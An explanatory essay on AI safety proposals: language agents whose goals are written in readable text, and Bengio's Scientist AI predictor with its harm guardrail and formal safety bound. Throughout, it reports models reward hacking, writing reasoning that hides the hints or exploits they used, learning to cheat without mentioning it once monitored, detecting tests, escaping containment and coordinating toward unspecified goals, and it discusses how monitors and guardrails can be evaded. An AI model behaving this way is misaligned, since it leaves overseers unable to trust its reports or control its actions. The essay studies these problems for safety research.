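The gate at the refund desk works because the shop can list the few harmful things its assistant could do and look up the relevant facts in its own records. An AI that outperformed people at most kinds of work would act in situations where neither is possible. Nobody could list every way to gain improper control over a company, and no database would show whether a given plan would lead to it. Safety would depend much more on the AI's goals.

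There are two arguments that separation would still help. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued in 2023 for agents that keep their goals and plans in text people can read. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes making the most powerful component a pure predictor with no goals of its own and leaving any action to ordinary code around it.

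### Goals written in plain language

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use the term *language agent* for a system that stores its beliefs, goals and plans as sentences, much as the simulated townspeople in *Generative Agents* stored their observations. Code feeds those sentences to a language model, which works out what to do next. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare this with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network's parameters to increase a numerical reward.

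A *misspecified reward* reinforces the wrong behavior. For example, researchers wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The agent learned to flip the brick over instead. With a language agent, a person can write "put the red brick on the blue one", which the model interprets as ruling out flipping the brick.

A *misgeneralized goal* matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. One agent learned to open chests with keys in a setting with many chests and few keys. In a new setting with few chests and many keys, it also sought keys it didn't need. Another agent, which had learned to find a yellow diagonal line, tended to choose a yellow gem over a red line. A person can tell a language agent whether colour or shape matters.

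The last problem is *uninterpretability*. Nobody can easily read a goal from a network's parameters, but people, or a weaker AI, can read a language agent's files and stop a dangerous plan. The model that writes the plans remains opaque, but Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that human brains are opaque too, and people still explain each other's behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires.

They conclude that estimates of the risk of losing control of AI should fall roughly tenfold because of language agents. To illustrate this, they take Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 estimate and lower the probabilities of three of its four steps, first by a lot and then by less.

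| Step, given the ones before it | Carlsmith | Large reductions | Modest reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| Some systems start seeking power | 65% | 32.5% | 49% |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All four | 10% | 0.05% | 1.9% |

The reductions are assumptions, so the bottom row shows only what would follow if they were right. They also account for how likely developers are to build language agents.

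Seth Herd, who has long studied how the brain makes decisions, made a related argument. He expected developers to surround language models with memory, planning and self-checking to make them more useful. The surrounding code could repeatedly add top-level goals to the model's input, including the goal of accepting correction, and could call in a person when a plan seemed to conflict with them. Since developers would build such systems anyway, he thought these safeguards would take little extra work. Herd also warned that the transcripts would soon be too long for people to read, that training might lead models to hide information in their text, and that a system's interpretation of its goals could drift as it learned.

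### Does the text show what drives the model?

Both arguments depend on the written goals and plans controlling what the agent does. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini considered whether a future model might develop its own goals and work them into a plan for something like a Valentine's Day party. They replied that the model isn't told its outputs are driving an agent, and that it would have to store any long-term scheme in the agent's memory, where people could read it.

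The first half of that reply is out of date. Developers now train models to work as agents, and Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that some models can detect a test and adjust their behaviour. The second half relies on a harmful plan looking harmful in writing, but in the memory-poisoning tests, attacks often passed the checks when the harm was spread over several harmless-looking records.

There was already some evidence in 2023 that written reasoning can mislead. Turpin and colleagues put remarks such as "I think the answer is (B)" into prompts and found that the reasoning written by GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes supported the suggested answer without mentioning the remark. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could not reproduce this with GPT-4, and added that a language agent would not receive biased prompts. But agents read emails, web pages and customers' messages, which are full of suggestions,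 such as the coffee-machine customer's remark about a promised refund.

Later models showed the same problem. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic's researchers added hints to test questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The researchers also trained models on tasks with a flaw in the scoring. In five of six settings, the models exploited the flaw more than 99% of the time and mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

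Written reasoning is still useful to a monitor. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), OpenAI's researchers caught far more cheating on coding tasks by reading a model's reasoning than by watching its actions alone. But when they penalised the model for reasoning that showed it intended to cheat, it learned to cheat without writing about it. The 2026 findings in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* are also mixed.

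The claim about misspecified rewards has also held up only partly. Current models understand what "put the red brick on the blue one" means, but developers also train them with rewards, for example for code that passes its tests. An agent's goal may therefore be written in English, but a reward formula has still shaped the model that reads it. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio describes recent incidents in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks, tried to evade detection, and coordinated toward goals that nobody had specified.

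Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also suggested adding written limits such as "Do not harm humans". Jing's tests of written instructions are discouraging, since models told to seek approval before dangerous commands still let most of the disguised ones through. A readable plan is good evidence of what an agent is about to do, but much weaker evidence of what it would do if nobody were reading. Developers should avoid training that teaches the model to hide its plan.

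### How the Scientist AI would work

The second argument is about preventing unwanted goals from forming. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 paper by Yoshua Bengio and co-authors, proposed a "Scientist AI". Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, then founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to build it. The 2026 paper gives the formal argument.

Bengio and colleagues trace the risk to two parts of current training. Models learn to imitate human text, which may include imitating human drives such as self-preservation. Developers then reward outputs that people approve of, which favours outputs that influence people. The Scientist AI would avoid both and, like a weather model, estimate what is likely without preferring any outcome.

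The first step, which the paper calls *contextualization*, is to mark claims as claims. Software would treat measurements, program outputs and proven theorems in the training data as facts, and turn nearly every other record into a statement that a certain source said something at a certain time. For example, "The customer wrote on Monday that staff promised her a refund" is true whether or not anybody promised one.

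The system must then explain each such record, and one explanation it must consider is that the claim is true. This gives it practice at judging claims as well as repeating them. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with pages stating that the Earth is flat. An ordinary model would become more likely to repeat the claim, while the Scientist AI would mainly learn more about the people who make it.

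The second step is to train toward a *Bayesian posterior*, the probability that follows from combining prior beliefs with the evidence. If $P_0$ is the prior and $D$ the marked data, the target for a statement $y$ in context $x$ is

$$P(y\mid x)=P_0(y\mid x,D)$$

Suppose staff promise refunds in 10% of cases like the coffee machine. Of customers who received a promise, 90% mention it, and 5% of the others mention one anyway. The probability that this customer received a promise is then

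$$\frac{0.10\times0.90}{0.10\times0.90+0.90\times0.05}=67\%$$

The real target covers every factual statement that anyone could write down, with a prior that favours short explanations. Nobody can compute this exactly, so a neural network, the *Predictor*, approximates it. The *Explainer* generates intermediate statements that might bear on a question, and the Predictor estimates the probability of each one. Bengio and colleagues call an answer "honest", even if it is wrong, when it depends only on the prior, the data and the model, and not on what the answer might cause.

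The third step, *consequence invariance*, forbids training from rewarding, penalising or selecting a version of the Predictor because of what its predictions cause. For example, if the developers of a system that forecasts bank runs kept whichever version had the best record after release, they might favour one that issued alarming forecasts, because an alarming forecast can cause the run it predicts. Under the rule, each training run uses a fixed set of data, and anything learned after release can enter only a later training run.

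The Predictor still has to answer questions about its own influence, such as how likely a bank run would be if it published a forecast of 90%. Two different forecasts may each come true if published, so accuracy can't determine which to choose. Publishing 5% might keep depositors calm enough that the chance really is 5%, while publishing 90% might cause a panic that makes 90% correct. In the paper's design, the surrounding code makes the choice and must follow an explicit rule, such as "publish the safer one". Fornasiere and colleagues say getting accurate answers to these what-if questions is an open problem.

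The fourth step puts any action in the scaffold, where people can inspect the code. Before the scaffold releases an answer or takes an action, it asks the Predictor how much this would raise the chance of a harm $H$ that people have defined. It measures the increase in log-odds, where $\text{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$:

$$\Delta=\text{logit}\,Q(H\mid\text{release})-\text{logit}\,Q(H\mid\text{withhold})$$

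Here $Q$ is the Predictor's estimate, and a negative $\Delta$ counts as zero. If $\Delta$ reaches a threshold, the scaffold withholds the answer. With a threshold of 0.5, the scaffold withholds an answer that raises the chance of harm from 1% to 2% ($\Delta = 0.70$) but releases one that raises it from 1% to 1.2% ($\Delta = 0.18$).

This resembles Sun's design but differs from the refund gate, because the key input is an estimate of harm rather than a date on record. The arrangement therefore depends on whether people can trust the estimate.

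### What the safety bound says

A trained network depends partly on chance, since training starts from random parameters and takes the data in random order. The same method could therefore produce many different Predictors. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor *dangerous* if using it with its guardrail would raise the log-odds of $H$ by more than a limit the designers have set. Their Theorem 5.26 states that, at every step of training,

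$$P(\text{dangerous})\le C\times R$$

The paper groups Predictors by their loss, which measures how far their answers are from the target. $R$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training. $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share of any group.

The proof is simple arithmetic. After training, the dangerous share of each group is at most $C\times R$, so the average over the groups is also at most $C\times R$. If $R$ is one in a trillion and $C$ is 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a billion. If $C$ is instead a trillion, the bound is 100%, which gives the designers no assurance. The safety argument depends on the reasons for thinking that both $C$ and $R$ are small.

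| Assumption | What it does | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The data and prior are neutral | Keeps the target itself from steering toward harm | Somebody selects data to produce a certain effect |
| Only the honest posterior has zero loss | Makes honest answers the goal of training | The loss gives little weight to questions about harm |
| Training ignores consequences | Gives a reason to expect a small $C$ | Developers pick a version by its results in use |
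| Dangerous Predictors are rare at every level of loss | Makes $R$ small | One shared error is enough to cause the harm |
| Training does not greatly enrich them | Limits $C$ | Something useful for accuracy also goes with danger |
| The guardrail would be adequate with perfect estimates | Makes the end point of training safe | Many small risks add up |

The last assumption is easy to overlook. Suppose a system releases 1,000 answers, each of which raises the log-odds of a disaster by only 0.01, far below any sensible threshold. If these increases add up, a disaster that began with a one in 10,000 chance ends with a 69% chance. Bengio and colleagues accept that checking each answer separately doesn't rule this out, and suggest a risk budget shared across all releases.

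The paper also gives a simpler result for readers who doubt the claim about $C$. If training brings the Predictor close enough to the target, and the guardrail would be adequate with perfect estimates, the system is safe in the limit. This does not guarantee that the imperfect versions produced before that limit are safe, and every real system will be an imperfect version.

### Why dangerous predictors might be rare

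The argument covers harms that need many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, a Scientist AI checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot, and the harm is serious damage to 100 initially healthy users. Suppose this takes 100 wrongly approved replies per user, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of Predictors make any one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all of them is

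$$0.01^{10{,}000}=10^{-20{,}000}$$

*Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) makes the same point with the board game Go. If one move in 100 is good enough and a game takes 100 such moves, random play finds a winning line with probability $10^{-200}$.

Winning strategies are rare in Go, but programs such as AlphaGo find them because their training rewards winning. Rarity protects people only if nothing in training favors the rare cases, so the paper forbids any signal about consequences.

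The chatbot example depends almost entirely on the errors being independent. A Predictor that consistently underestimated the harm done by flattery could approve all 10,000 replies because of that single flaw. If one Predictor in a million had the flaw, $R$ would be at least one in a million at that level of loss, however many replies the harm required. Two proof checkers that shared copied code had the same problem.

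Bengio and colleagues say that their figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. Their appendix replaces it with a more careful bound on the dangerous share of a group after training:

$$\text{share}\le e^{\,K+K_0+\ln N-d\Psi}$$

$K$ measures how much the information available during training reveals about which Predictors are dangerous. $K_0$ measures how strongly the random starting networks are already biased toward danger, and $N$ is the number of different error patterns that would cause the harm. The last term, $d\Psi$, measures how rare those patterns are and grows with $d$, roughly the number of questions the Predictor can answer. Because $d$ is enormous, the authors expect the last term to outweigh the others. They also state that $\Psi$ could fall sharply if harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the loss. A consistent blind spot about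 one kind of harm might be such a case.

Experiments could refute the claim by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar loss, which would show that $R$ is too large, but they could not confirm that $R$ is small enough. The accurate Predictors matter most, and nobody can estimate what share of them is dangerous by sampling random networks, because a random network is almost never accurate.

Another worry is that a highly capable network might contain a hidden process with aims of its own. The reply is that such a process would either show up in the Explainer's statements or have to distort many estimates of harm, which training penalises. The paper acknowledges that a network could hold beliefs it never expresses in words. Bengio argues that a guardrail can still work when some beliefs go unstated, because it can refuse whenever the system is unsure. He also says he can't completely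 rule out that the meaning of the system's statements might drift from what the words normally mean.

### What the result leaves out

The theorem covers one danger, a Predictor that develops hidden goals. It doesn't cover people who use an honest Predictor to do harm, or errors caused by too little data or computing power. It also doesn't cover prompt injection, interactions between Predictors, or larger agents built on a Predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states the main exclusions and calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

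The bound also measures danger by the ideal posterior's estimates. If the data contain too little information about a hazard, even a perfect Predictor will underestimate it, and the system will still count as safe under the theorem. The refund desk had a smaller version of this problem when its delivery date was wrong. People also have to define $H$, and the guardrail does not check for harms outside that definition.

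Bengio and colleagues list requirements for the data-marking step but give no finished method for carrying it out. Some cases are easy: a proven theorem is a fact, and a social media post is a claim. Others require judgement, such as a published measurement, which may be a fact about the world or only a claim by its authors. The Predictor treats anything marked as a fact as true, so the paper's rule is to mark doubtful records as claims. This is cautious but leaves fewer facts to learn from.

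The full design also cannot start from an existing language model, so someone would have to train a large system from scratch. In the interview *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (80,000 Hours, April 2026), Bengio described two cheaper experiments. In one, LawZero would train small models from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. In the other, it would fine-tune existing open models. Fine-tuning loses the mathematical guarantee but could show fairly soon whether models can become more honest without becoming less capable.

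### Answers that steer people

A system with no goals can still have a lot of influence through its answers. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critique of the 2025 proposal, gives the example of asking such a system how to cure cancer. The steps in its answer might include building an AI agent to do the work, and people who followed them would then have the kind of dangerous agent the proposal was meant to avoid.

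The later design partly addresses this problem, because its guardrail estimates the harm from releasing each answer. Fornasiere and colleagues would also stop users from asking what an agent would do. Otherwise a user could ask what an expert chemist in the user's position would do to make an illegal drug, and get instructions in the form of a prediction. These measures make the influence of answers easier to control but don't remove it. In the bank-run example, whoever writes the rule for choosing between two accurate forecasts still influences what depositors do, although other people can read the rule and object to it.

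### Whether good prediction requires acting

According to the same critique, a system that only observes cannot learn what causes what. People who take a drug may recover more often because the drug works, or because healthier patients are more likely to receive it. A researcher can settle the question by acting, in this case by assigning the drug at random and comparing recovery rates.

However, the action doesn't have to come from the Predictor. A record of a randomised trial supports the same conclusion whoever ran the trial, and the training data would contain many such records. Bengio and colleagues also allow the scaffold to search databases, run simulations and give the Predictor the results as context. If a learned component chooses which tools to use, its training must reward better predictions, not effects on the world.

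This answers the claim that such a system could never learn about causes, but not the practical objection in *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* that an AI does better science when it seeks out its own information. A system that has to wait for people or audited code to run each experiment will probably learn more slowly in a new field, where few trials have been run.

### Whether the scaffold brings the agent back

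An honest predictor can become an agent with very little extra code. The code lists possible actions, uses the predictor to estimate how likely each is to achieve the user's goal safely, and carries out the one with the highest estimate. Bengio describes roughly this way of building an agent in the 80,000 Hours interview.

A scaffold that searches enough plans will probably find a harmful one that the guardrail wrongly passes. If harmful shortcuts also score well on the user's goal, the scaffold will tend to choose them. Heavy selection causes the same problem for any scoring function, and it can happen even if the Predictor has no hidden goal.

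Bengio told 80,000 Hours that any imperfect guardrail will fail against an agent trained to defeat it. He proposes training the agent and guardrail together as a single network that answers questions about both actions and harm. Training could then keep the agent away from plans whose harm estimates are uncertain. The agent would no longer be trained to defeat the guardrail, but the network may make the same mistake in both roles, and avoiding uncertain estimates would not catch a harm estimate that is confident but wrong.

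Bengio also said that the mathematics behind the Predictor's guarantee extends to such an agent. The July 2026 paper's result does not cover agents, and LawZero describes them as a current research direction. Readable scaffold code has a clear benefit, because anyone can see its goal and where it checks for harm. But as with language agents, the plans that pass through the code may be far too long for anyone to check, even if the code itself is short.

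### Whether anybody would use it

A safe design protects few people if its developers' rivals build something more powerful. Linch, a commenter on the 80,000 Hours interview, imagines two armies with equally intelligent AI. One army's AI answers questions about where to aim, while the other's fires the weapons itself. The second army has an advantage. A business that asks an AI for advice would be at a similar disadvantage against one staffed entirely by AI.

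Bengio replies that the Scientist AI can use the same network designs as current models and mostly the same data, so training one need not cost much more. He also expects it to handle unfamiliar situations better because it learns causes, but nobody has shown this at scale. Even if it cost no more than current models, building one at the frontier would take billions of dollars. LawZero had raised about $35 million from donors by April 2026, and The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that it has since received CAN$300 million from the Canadian and German governments.

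Another commenter, Michael Dickens, thinks the proposal would be more promising after a global ban on superintelligent AI. Without one, he says, some developers would never ask the Scientist AI whether their plans were safe. Others would hear that a plan would probably end in disaster and go ahead anyway, fearing that someone more reckless would get there first. Bengio agrees that technical safety is not enough and calls for international agreements. He argues that governments would find it easier to regulate if a safe and capable alternative existed.

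The guardrail is the use least exposed to competition, because a company could add it to an agent it already has. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio accepted that a monitor as capable as the agent would roughly double the computation needed, though he thinks one that specialises in predicting harm could be smaller. The guardrail would also be more independent than a copy of the agent used as a monitor. But another company would have trained the agent, probably with rewards, so the guardrail would face the kind of opponent that Bengio's joint training is meant to avoid.
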